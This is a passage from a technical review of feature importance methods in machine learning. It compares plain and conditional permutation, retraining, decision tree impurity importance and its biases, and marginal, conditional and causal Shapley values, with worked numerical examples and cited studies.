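When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind, their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal. This variation also changes the predictions for shuffled cases and can raise the measured importance.

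Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and got a partly different result. At a correlation of 0.9, the importance of the two correlated features rose for the forest but stayed close to its uncorrelated value for the neural network. The network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forest, so it had presumably learned something close to the true linear formula, which extrapolates well. Flexible models therefore risk inflating the importance of correlated features, but they don't always do so.

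Borgonovo and colleagues found a much larger distortion in the Boston housing data, which has 506 cases and 13 features. They fitted a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features, and it explained about 92% of the variance in house prices in the test data. Plain permutation ranked ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, as by far the most important feature, with an importance of about 220. The variance of the house prices is only 84, so after the shuffle the model did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic values, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72, and highway access and the property tax rate ranked highest.

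The random forest was the least affected of the three models in the Boston data, although it was the most affected in the simulation. A forest averages prices from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those prices for any input. A regression that includes products of features has no such limit and can extrapolate worse than a forest. The result for linear models therefore applies only to plain weighted sums of the features.

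### Can a useless feature keep a positive importance?

An irrelevant feature can gain importance without extrapolation by a complicated model. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) proves that this can happen even in a linear model if the feature is correlated with relevant ones. In the proof, the model is trained once on a limited sample, and the irrelevant feature's importance does not shrink to zero as the amount of new test data grows.

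Suppose the response equals x₁ plus some noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Both features have a variance of 1. Because of noise in the training sample, the fitted weights are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. The two errors nearly cancel because x₁ and x₂ are usually close together. Apart from the noise, the squared error is 0.1² times the average squared difference between the features, or 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Shuffling x₂ raises the average squared difference to 2 and the error to 0.02, so the importance of x₂ is 0.018, no matter how many new cases the analyst collects.

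More training data would help, because the fitted weights would move closer to 1 and 0. But researchers who use importance to find measurements related to a disease usually have one training set of fixed size. If they count every feature with a clearly positive importance as a discovery, some of their discoveries will be false. The importance correctly reflects the model, which gives x₂ a weight of 0.1, but it is misleading about the disease.

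### A test for extrapolation

Analysts can check whether a shuffle has forced a model to extrapolate by comparing the distribution of its predictions before and after shuffling, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. In the Boston regression, shuffling ZN produced a long tail of predictions that largely disappeared under the restricted shuffle.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a formal test of whether shuffling a feature makes a random forest extrapolate. Each tree in the forest sorts a case into a group called a leaf and bases its prediction on the training cases there. Foote and Krizanc measure the average distance between a shuffled case and the training cases in its leaves. Some distance is normal even after a harmless shuffle, so they add a column of random numbers to the data before training and use the distances after shuffling that column as a baseline. To test whether a feature's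 distances differ from the baseline by more than chance, they repeatedly swap the feature and baseline labels at random within each pair of distances. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as extreme as the real one, and a small p-value indicates extrapolation.

In simulations with 500 cases, the test gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for two correlated features, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also worked when the two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Each nearly determines the other, but their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would not show the dependence. In data on 178 Italian wines, the test gave low p-values for four features, including alcohol and color intensity, whose importance plain permutation greatly overstated compared with conditional permutation.

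Foote and Krizanc treat conditional permutation, which allows only realistic shuffles, as the correct method, but this is debatable. One of their simulations had eight features, six of them in two correlated groups of three. Plain permutation of the forest's inputs ranked the two independent features last, while conditional permutation ranked them first. The formula that generated the data adds all eight features with equal weights, so shuffling each feature in the formula itself would give a tie. Part of the gap between the two rankings comes from extrapolation, and the rest arises because the two methods measure different things.

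The test also breaks down when there are many features, because distances in high-dimensional data all become similar. With 50 to 150 cases, the p-values for correlated features rose as Foote and Krizanc increased the number of features from 10 to 250. Genetic datasets can have thousands of features. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining the features into a few groups and testing those.

### Conditional shuffling

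Conditional permutation changes only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. In the version by Chamma and colleagues, the analyst trains a random forest to predict the feature from the other columns, subtracts the prediction from each value, shuffles the remainders across cases, and adds them back to the predictions. For B1 in the six-column example, the best prediction from the other columns is A, and the remainder is B1's own noise. Shuffling that noise flips 10.6% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 15.5% for a plain shuffle of B1.

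Conditional permutation shows whether the model uses information in the feature that the other columns lack. It also fixes the problem of the useless feature. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a conditional shuffle keeps x₂ as close to x₁ as before, so the error stays at 0.002 and the importance is zero. Chamma and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions and with enough data, a statistical test based on conditional permutation keeps the rate of false discoveries at the level the analyst chose.

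This method requires an extra model for each feature, and the result is only as good as these models. Foote and Krizanc report that an older version built into random forests works for up to about 500 cases but becomes too slow for larger datasets. Shuffling the remainders can also produce impossible values, such as a proportion above 1. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by converting each value's rank in its column to a Gaussian scale, shuffling the remainders on that scale, and converting back. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly Gaussian on that scale.

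### Retraining without the feature

Leave-one-out retraining removes a column, trains a new model on the rest and records the loss in accuracy. Each model works with the kind of data it was trained on, so none has to predict impossible cases. A hospital, for example, might use the method to find out how much accuracy it would lose without the results of an expensive blood test.

Measuring importance by deleting a feature and retraining requires one round of training for every feature. The importances also describe the new models, not the one already in use, and retraining alone can change a ranking. Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling the column before retraining instead of deleting it, so that both models have the same number of features and are easier to compare.

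They tried this variant on data from a bike-sharing service, using a random forest to predict hourly rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's permutation method but quite low after shuffling and retraining, probably because other features, such as the month, contain much of the same information. An analyst who kept only the top features under Breiman's method might have included temperature and left out the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

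For linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that conditional permutation and retraining give the same ranking, apart from small estimation errors. Both importances are proportional to the feature's squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. In their ten-feature simulation, the methods also agreed for forests and neural networks, and all of them ranked the two correlated features lower than plain permutation did.

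### Shuffling features in groups

Conditional permutation and retraining can both drop an important set of features from the top of a ranking. If two columns are identical, each adds nothing given the other, so both get an importance of zero. Shuffling or removing correlated features as a group solves this by measuring how much the model depends on the whole group. This takes no more computation than handling a single feature, but the analyst has to choose the groups, and the result doesn't rank the features within a group.

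This table shows the share of predictions that change under each method in the six-column example. For retraining, we assume the new classifier is the best possible one for the remaining columns. A and N score zero under every method.

| Method | Each B | All three B columns | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle | 0.155 | 0.389 | 0.272 |
| Conditional shuffle | 0.106 | 0.185 | 0.272 |
| Removal and retraining | 0.075 | 0.133 | 0.199 |

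The group ranks above D under the plain shuffle but below it under the other two methods, because A carries much of the information in the B columns. If A were deleted from the table, the conditional shuffle would give the group 0.389 and retraining would give it 0.301, and the group would rank above D under every method. The original classifier ignores A, so deleting it would not change the classifier's predictions. Conditional importance thus depends on which columns the table includes, even those the model does not use.

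### The case for plain permutation

Plain permutation shows what a particular fitted model does with its inputs, so deleting a column the model doesn't use leaves the scores unchanged. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof by Verdinelli and Wasserman that a feature's effect on a model's output under plain shuffling is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. Conditional permutation lacks this guarantee, because if a classifier relies entirely on one of two identical columns, it gives that column an importance of zero.

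The guarantee matters if the correlation might not hold when the model is in use. A sensor can fail, a clerk can mistype an entry, and a visitor to the hospital can suppress a cough before filling in the form. Each of these events changes one input and leaves the others as they were, much as a shuffle does. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier would respond has a reason to include combinations that are rare or absent in the training data.

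On this view, permutation worked correctly when it gave importance to the irrelevant feature x₂. The forest's predictions did depend on x₂ in the empty corners of the plot, and permutation detected this. It would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ affects the response.

The defense is more convincing about whether a model uses a feature than about how much the feature matters. The importance of 220 for ZN correctly describes how the Boston regression behaves when ZN values are shuffled among the houses. But most of that score comes from combinations of feature values that no real house has, and it explains very little about why the model predicts the prices it does for real houses. Shapley values raise the same dispute over unrealistic inputs.

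## Where is decision tree importance biased?

Impurity importance tends to be too high for features with many different values, and in deep trees even columns of random numbers get a positive score. It can also be too low for a feature that resembles another one. Calculating it doesn't require shuffling, so it avoids the unrealistic inputs that distort permutation importance.

### How a tree chooses its questions

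The usual measure of how mixed a group is in class is its Gini impurity, the probability that two cases drawn at random from the group (with replacement) belong to different classes. If a fraction p of the group is in class 1 and the rest is in class 0,

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

Gini impurity is 0 if all the cases have the same class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes. A tree that predicts a number uses the variance of the response instead.

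The fitting algorithm starts with all the training cases and tries many yes-or-no questions about the features. For each question, it computes

decrease = impurity of the group − (share answering yes × their impurity) − (share answering no × their impurity)

and keeps the question with the largest decrease. It then repeats the search in each of the two new groups, and stops when a group is pure or too small to divide. The search is greedy, meaning that it never accepts a weaker question now to get a better one later.

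The importance of a feature in one tree adds up the decreases from its questions, weighted by how many cases each question affects:

importance of feature j = sum over questions t about j of (Nₜ/n) × decreaseₜ

Here n is the number of training cases and Nₜ is the number that reach question t. A feature's importance in a forest is the average of its importance in each tree. The trees differ because the algorithm trains each one on a random sample of the cases and considers only a random selection of features for each question.

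A tree's feature importances add up to the impurity of the training set minus the impurity left in the leaves. If every leaf is pure and the classes are balanced, they total 0.5, even if none of the features predicts anything.

### Explaining a forest or imitating another classifier

When the classifier is a tree or a forest, impurity importance describes how the training algorithm built it. For any other classifier, impurity importance describes a surrogate tree or forest, which is trained on the classifier's outputs instead of the true classes and may use columns that the classifier does not use.

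This happens at the first split of a surrogate tree for the six-column example. Half the cases are in class 1, so the impurity starts at 0.5. The table shows the effect of splitting each feature at zero.

| Feature | Weight in the score | Share of class 1 above the cut | Decrease in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 74.8% | 0.123 |
| Each B | 1 | 73.0% | 0.106 |
| D | 25 | 69.9% | 0.079 |
| N | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |

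The tree splits first on A, which the classifier doesn't use. A summarizes the three B columns and predicts their sum better than any one of them does. The tree assigns no importance to N, which is an improvement on the variance ranking. Units don't matter, because a cut at the same point divides the cases identically in meters and millimeters.

These figures cover only the first of many questions in a full tree. In both groups it creates, cutting D at zero gives a further decrease of 0.079, compared with about 0.03 for a second question about A or one about a B column. A tree with these three questions gives importances of 0.123 to A, 0.079 to D, and 0 to the B columns. A deeper tree would eventually need the B columns, since A does not determine their sum.

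An analyst should therefore check how often the surrogate agrees with the original classifier. The single question about A agrees with it on 74.8% of cases, so its ranking describes a rather poor imitation. But even perfect agreement would not prove that the surrogate and the classifier use the same columns. If the table contained an exact copy of D, a surrogate could use the copy instead of D without changing any predictions. One remedy is to remove every column with a plain permutation importance of zero before training the surrogate. In the example, this removes A and N, and the surrogate's first question is then about a B column.

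### Features with many possible cut points

The algorithm can split a yes-or-no column in only one way. It can split four unordered categories into two groups in seven ways, and twenty categories in 524,287 ways. Because the algorithm keeps only the best split, a column with more possible splits is more likely to produce a large decrease in impurity by chance.

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) tested Gini importance for bias on artificial data with 120 cases and five columns. One column was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first test, the class was a coin flip unrelated to any column, so all five should have had the same importance. Over 1,000 repetitions, Gini importance was strongly biased toward the continuous column and those with many categories.

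In the second test, the two-category column was informative. At the strongest setting, the probability of class 1 was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Yet the column's average importance was only slightly higher than when it had been uninformative, and Gini importance failed to identify it. The bias also hurt the predictions. The forests misclassified 40% of new cases, whereas a rule based on that column alone would misclassify only 30%.

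Strobl and colleagues recommend using forests of conditional inference trees instead. These trees choose a feature with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories, and only then look for a cut point. With this method, the error fell to 34%. They also found that sampling cases with replacement for each tree, the usual method, adds to the bias. It leaves out some cases and repeats others, which exaggerates accidental patterns, especially in features with many categories. Drawing a smaller sample without replacement solved this problem.

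Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, disputes that the choice among many cut points is the main cause. He repeated the first test with trees that pick both the feature and the cut at random, so that no feature could win by having more chances. The same kind of bias appeared. He argues that the real problem is estimating impurity from small groups. Louppe measures mixing by entropy, an alternative to Gini impurity that equals 1 bit for an even mix of two classes. If a question sorts N cases by a useless feature with c categories, with one branch for each category, the entropy appears to fall by an average of about

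(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

For 120 cases, the error is 0.006 bits for two categories and 0.114 bits for twenty. It grows further down the tree, where the groups are smaller. Louppe therefore thinks that conditional inference trees avoid the bias mostly because they stop growing once their tests find no clear pattern. He calls these conclusions exploratory, but the experiment shows that the bias can arise without any search for the best cut, and he also found that searching makes it worse.

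### Credit for noise in deep trees

A split can't increase the impurity of the cases used to choose it, so the decrease credited to a feature is never negative. A feature that is only noise can therefore gain importance by chance, and no negative decreases offset the gain.

Suppose the classes of n cases are coin flips, and the algorithm splits every group in half on a useless feature without searching for the best split. The halves differ slightly by chance, so each split adds 1/(2n) to the feature's importance on average, wherever it is in the tree. A tree with m cases in each leaf has about n/m splits, which add up to about 1/(2m). This is 0.005 for leaves of 100 cases, but the entire 0.5 for leaves of one case.

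Real trees do search for the best cut, which adds to the noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, prove that the expected total importance of the useless features is at most

C × d × log(np)/m

where C is a constant, d is the maximum depth of the tree, p is the number of features, and m is now the smallest allowed leaf. Doubling the number of features barely changes this bound, while halving the leaf size doubles it. The proof assumes that the useless features are independent of the relevant ones, so it doesn't cover a feature like A.

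The bound suggests that limiting the depth or requiring larger leaves would reduce the bias. Louppe found that limiting the depth worked in the five-column test. In trees with one random question each, a weakly informative two-category column had nearly six times the importance of any useless column, but in deeper trees the useless columns overtook it. Shallow trees may predict less well, but Li and colleagues point out that an analyst can keep the deep trees and count only the questions near the top. With 1,000 cases, this would mean roughly the first five levels of a balanced tree.

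### Measuring the decrease on other cases

Li and colleagues also propose a correction that uses every level. Simply remeasuring the decreases in impurity on each tree's out-of-bag cases, which it did not train on, would still assign importance to noise, because dividing any set of cases can only lower its impurity or leave it unchanged.

To correct the bias, Li and colleagues first rewrite impurity importance as an average over cases. They follow each case through the tree and, at every question about feature j, record how the share of class 1 changes from the old group to the new one. Adding up a case's changes, multiplying the sum by its class (0 or 1), and averaging over the training cases gives half the feature's Gini importance. If the feature is useless, the changes reflect chance patterns in those same training cases, so the average is still positive. Li and colleagues therefore average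 over the out-of-bag cases, whose classes did not influence the changes. For a useless feature, this average is close to zero and can even be negative.

They tested this on 1,000 artificial cases with 50 features, each with 2 to 51 possible values. Five of the ten features with the fewest values influenced the class, which makes the test especially hard for impurity importance. They also used real measurements from 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, with artificial classes that depended on five of the 80 features. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen useless one, so random ranking would score 0.5. Deep trees could have leaves with a single case, while shallow trees had at least 100 cases in each leaf.

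| Importance measure | Artificial, deep | Artificial, shallow | Genome, deep | Genome, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Decreases measured again out of bag | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues' out-of-bag correction | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Corrected Gini importance | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
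| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

In deep trees on the artificial data, ordinary impurity importance did much worse than guessing because it systematically ranked useless features with many values above the relevant ones. The out-of-bag correction removed most of this bias. Permutation did no better than guessing, probably because the signal was so weak that the forests predicted poorly even before any feature was shuffled. When the artificial response was numeric and even noisier, the correction reached only 0.52 in deep trees, since removing a bias can't recover a signal that the forest failed to learn.

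The corrected Gini importance in the table comes from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018). It builds on an earlier method that adds useless artificial features to the data and measures how much importance they gain by chance. Nembrini and colleagues report that their version has no bias related to the number of categories and is almost as fast as the ordinary measure. Its scores near 0.5 on the artificial data are consistent with the absence of that bias, but they also show that it rarely picked out the relevant features.

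### Intervals for small leaves

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the problem of small leaves. Its method corrects the Shapley values of a tree's predictions rather than the tree's impurity importance. It keeps the tree's questions fixed and calculates how much each Shapley value could change if the training data had included a few more cases of unknown class.

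If 20 of the 60 cases in a leaf are in class 1, adding one case would change that share to 20/61 or 21/61. In a leaf whose only case is in class 1, adding one could lower the share from 1 to 1/2. Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of such shares, so the method can compute an interval for it without retraining. Ranking features by the smallest magnitude in each interval lowers the rank of features whose values depend on small leaves.

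This ranking scored 0.83 at separating relevant from useless features in a test with 2,000 cases, modeled on Li and colleagues' artificial data. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.82, and an out-of-bag version of SHAP scored 0.85. The test had only five repetitions, so the gain of 0.01 over ordinary SHAP is weak evidence of an improvement. Zhu and colleagues say their method reduces the credit given to uninformative features with many values, but they don't claim it removes the bias completely.

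The intervals may be more useful for single predictions. For one patient whom a tree classified as not diabetic, the intervals for glucose (0.133 to 0.141) and body mass index (0.122 to 0.135) overlapped, while the interval for age was much lower (0.053 to 0.073). Glucose and body mass index were clearly the most important features, but their order was uncertain. Since the method never changes the tree's questions, it can't show whether another tree would have used different features.

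### Masking and duplicate features

If two features carry nearly the same information, the algorithm may always split on the slightly better one. This masks the other feature, whose importance can be zero even though a tree built without the better one would use it heavily. In the surrogate tree with three questions, A masks the B columns.

According to Louppe, the original 1984 definition of tree importance tried to compensate for masking. At every split, it also gave each feature credit for the split on that feature that best imitated the chosen one. Forests use a simpler definition, since a masked feature can still be chosen when its competitor is missing from the random selection. Considering only one random feature at each split removes masking, but it usually makes the forest less accurate.

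Without masking, similar features share the importance instead. Louppe tested this on the task of recognizing digits on an LED display from its segments. He added copies of the most important segment to the data, and with five or more copies, that segment became the least important. For completely random trees with unlimited data, he also derived exactly how much importance a feature loses to its copies. With seven features and one added copy, the original keeps 7/8 of its importance from splits at the root, but only 1/8 of its importance from splits made after all the other features have been used.

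Impurity importances are additive, so an analyst can sum them over a group of similar features to measure the group's credit. This helps when credit is diluted, but not when an unused feature such as A gets the credit. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues found in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008) that tree building itself tends to prefer correlated features. The out-of-bag correction doesn't solve this either, because A does predict the classifier's output on new cases. Li and colleagues leave correlated features as an open problem.

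### Interactions that the first question misses

Some features are informative only in combination. Suppose two columns contain independent coin flips, and the class is 1 if exactly one of them is heads (exclusive-or). Whichever column the first question is about, both groups still contain equal shares of the two classes, so the decrease is zero. A question about the other column then separates the classes perfectly, which gives that column the full decrease of 0.5.

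A single tree thus gives one column all the credit, although the two have identical roles. Averaging over a forest can even this out if both columns come first equally often. But nothing favors either column as the first question in a greedy search. In a real sample, a useless feature with many values may well be chosen instead because it shows a larger decrease by chance. A tree limited to one question would miss the pattern entirely, so the depth limit that protects against noise can also hide an interaction.

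Louppe found that adding copies of one column in an exclusive-or pair lowered that column's importance and raised the other's. The other column gets credit only if the first column or one of its copies comes earlier in the tree, which is more likely when there are more copies. In his formula for random trees, a single copy raises the other column's share of the credit from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves 1/6 each for the original and its copy.

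### The case for tree importance

Impurity importance takes almost no extra computation once the forest is trained, because the algorithm has already computed every impurity decrease to choose its splits. This makes it attractive for a first look at thousands of genes, if the features have similar numbers of distinct values or the analyst uses a corrected version.

Trees can also find nonlinear patterns. Suppose a feature has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the class is 1 if its value is below −1 or above 1. The feature's correlation with the class is zero, so a linear method would miss it. A tree needs only two cuts, at 1 and −1. The first lowers the impurity from 0.43 to 0.26 and the second lowers it to zero, so the feature gets all the importance. The cuts also show where the class changes, which a single importance score can't show.

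## What does a causal attribution intervene on?

A causal attribution can measure how the classifier's output responds to a change in one input, how the output responds to a change in a real quantity, or how the true outcome responds to that change. The same feature can have a large effect in one of these senses and none in another.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Raising one column of the six-column example by one standard deviation while holding the other inputs fixed increases the score by the column's weight times its standard deviation. This is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 for D and about 1.41 for each B. A and N have zero weight, so changing them does not change the score.

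Now suppose someone raises the real quantity that the column records. Raising A by one raises B1, B2 and B3 by one each, so the score rises by 3 even though the classifier never reads A. Raising B1 by one still adds 1.41, because no arrow runs from B1 to any other column.

| Feature | Input raised | Real quantity raised | Feature observed to be higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
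| Each B | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how far above average the score tends to be when a feature happens to be one standard deviation above its mean, without any intervention. Cases with a high B1 usually have a high A, and therefore a high B2 and B3, so they score 2.83 above average. An analyst who took this for the effect of B1 would overestimate it by a factor of two.

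The example has no separate true outcome, so suppose that A measures the severity of an infection, the B columns measure three symptoms, and the outcome is the length of the illness, which depends only on the infection. A drug against the infection would lower the score and shorten the illness, while a drug for one symptom would lower the score without shortening the illness, like the cough drops at the hospital door.

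### Shapley values

In most classifiers, unlike in a weighted sum, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing the credit among them. The most common rule is Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction.

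The calculation starts with no known features and reveals them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed. This change depends on which features came earlier, so the calculation averages over all possible orders:

value of feature j = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come before j, and the value function v(S) defines what counts as the prediction when only the features in S are known.

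Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. The values add up to the difference they are meant to explain. Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value. A feature that never changes v gets zero. When two games are added, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

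This uniqueness is a weaker argument than it looks, because the properties apply to the value function v, not to the classifier. They don't determine which value function to use, so two analysts who both follow the formula exactly can get different values for the same prediction.

The number of sets also doubles with every added feature. Aas and colleagues consider the exact calculation impractical beyond about ten features. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, therefore evaluates only a random sample of the sets.

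### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

A classifier needs a number in every column, so a value function has to fill in the unknown ones and average the predictions. The main options are:

- **Marginal:** draw the unknown features from the whole table, ignoring the known ones.
- **Conditional:** draw them from cases in which the known features have the given values.
- **Causal:** draw them from the distribution that would result if someone set the known features to these values in the world, written do(X = x).

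Many papers confusingly call the marginal version "interventional", because it intervenes on the classifier's input, and the conditional version "observational".

An example with two features shows how the results differ. Suppose the classifier's score is f = x₂, so it ignores x₁. Both features have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1, so its score is 1, while the average score is 0.

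Under every value function, the expected score is 0 if neither feature is known and 1 once x₂ is known. The value functions differ only in v(x₁), the expected score when only x₁ is known. If x₁ comes first in the order, it gets v(x₁). If it comes second, it gets nothing, because x₂ already determines the score. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so x₁ gets half of v(x₁) and x₂ gets the rest.

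| Value function | v(x₁) | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Causal, if X₁ causes X₂ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Causal, if X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, if a confounder links them | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The marginal version ignores the correlation, so x₂ stays at its average of 0 when only x₁ is known. The conditional version uses the correlation whatever its source. The causal version uses it only if setting X₁ would change X₂. The classifier and the data are the same in all five rows.

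### Marginal or conditional?

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values because intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, as the marginal version assumes.

Their main objection to conditional values is that a feature can get credit even though the classifier ignores it. In their example, two yes-or-no features are always equal, and the classifier returns the first. If both are 1, the conditional version gives each feature 1/4, while the marginal version gives 1/2 to the first and nothing to the second. The conditional result is consistent with Shapley's rule that a feature without influence gets zero, because knowing the second feature changes v even though changing that feature would not change the classifier's output.

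The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined v by conditional expectations, but its software used marginal ones because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think using marginal expectations was the right choice, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve on it.

Aas and colleagues were among those who had tried to improve it. They want v(S) to be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S, and the conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest squared error. In the two-feature case, a person who knew that x₁ = 1 would guess a score of 0.8, and it would be strange to guess 0. The conditional distribution is usually unknown, so Aas and colleagues estimate it by assuming a Gaussian distribution or a variant of one, or by giving more weight to cases that resemble the one being explained.

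Neither group's experiments can settle the dispute, because each group judged the results against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined a feature's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean. This is the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the conditional values were bound to look wrong. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley values as the truth. In their test with three Gaussian features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05, which shows how quickly the two definitions diverge.

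A separate complaint, which Chen and colleagues credit to Frye and colleagues, is that marginal values average over "impossible data points". Shuffling a column creates the same unrealistic rows.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. They call marginal values "true to the model".

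The result was almost guaranteed, because logistic regression computes a weighted sum, the log odds, and converts it to a probability. The marginal value of a feature, measured in log odds, is the change from setting that feature to its average. The experiment shows that conditional values can lead an applicant to change something the bank's model ignores, but not that an applicant could make these changes, or that changing one thing in real life would leave the others as they were.

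The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data", found more of the 40 genes by each position in the list than ranking them by marginal values, because genes that the lasso had left out also got credit. Both rankings beat a random order.

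This comparison is more informative, since neither version defined the correct answer. But being "true to the data" does not make conditional values causal, because they also give credit to genes that are merely correlated with one of the 40. They helped here because the lasso's choice within each group was partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues found that using an elastic net also helped. This linear model spreads its weights over correlated features, so its marginal values spread the credit too.

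The dispute has outlasted these arguments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes it as still live.

### Root causes

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues object to both marginal and conditional values. Marginal values give no credit to root causes that act only through other features, such as a genetic marker whose effects reach the model through later measurements. Conditional values credit root causes, but they also credit features that are correlated with a cause and have no effect of their own. Heskes and colleagues therefore use do() to intervene on the real quantities that the features measure, instead of on the model's inputs.

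They also split each feature's contribution into two parts. The direct effect comes from entering the feature's value while the unknown features keep their current distribution. The indirect effect comes from the change this value causes in that distribution. If X₁ causes X₂ in the two-feature case, the 0.4 for x₁ is entirely indirect and the 0.6 for x₂ is entirely direct. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

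Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with a model that used the date, the season and the weather. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012, which both had a temperature of about 13°C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The explanations based on marginal values were nearly the same for both days, and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Those based on causal values differed because they also included the effect of the season, and 13°C is rather cold for early October and warm for December.

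The causal explanation is closer to what most people would say about the weather. We don't yet know whether users find such explanations more helpful, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to find out.

One problem with causal values is that the Shapley formula averages over all orders of the features, including those that put an effect before its cause. *Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye and colleagues, uses only the orders in which causes come first. If X₁ causes X₂, this gives 0.8 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂, instead of 0.4 and 0.6. The choice of orders makes a large difference in the six-column example. This table shows the standard deviation of each feature's Shapley value across cases, which measures the value's typical size.

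| Value function and orders | A | Each B | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all orders | 0 | 1.41 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, all orders | 1.11 | 1.46 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Causal, all orders | 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Causal, causes first | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |

The marginal values match the effects of raising an input. The causal values match the effects of raising a real quantity, which rank A first, only when each cause comes before the features it affects. In a random order, half of the B columns on average are already known when A's turn comes, and A gets no credit for these. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) likewise explains that a feature keeps some credit even when another feature causes it, because some orders set the effect while its cause is still unknown.

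*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects to these orders because they rely on interventions that do not follow the process that generated the data. But Heskes and colleagues show that using only the causes-first orders can make the values unstable. Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of two independent inputs. When the output is 1, each input gets 1/4. Adding an arrow of strength zero from X₁ to X₂ in the causal graph changes neither the data nor the network, but the values become 0 and 1/2. Heskes and colleagues suggest using the causes-first orders when the features have a clear order in time, and all orders when the analyst is less sure of the graph.

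### When a useful feature looks protective

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how an attribution can mislead someone who wants to learn about the true outcome. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on both:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The last variable is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

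Suppose the glucose reading is 140. If the doctor knows nothing about breakfast, the probability of diabetes is about 61%. If the doctor then learns that the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrates, the probability falls to about 2%, because the meal explains the high reading. The conditional Shapley values are 0.17 for glucose and −0.30 for carbohydrates. A reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

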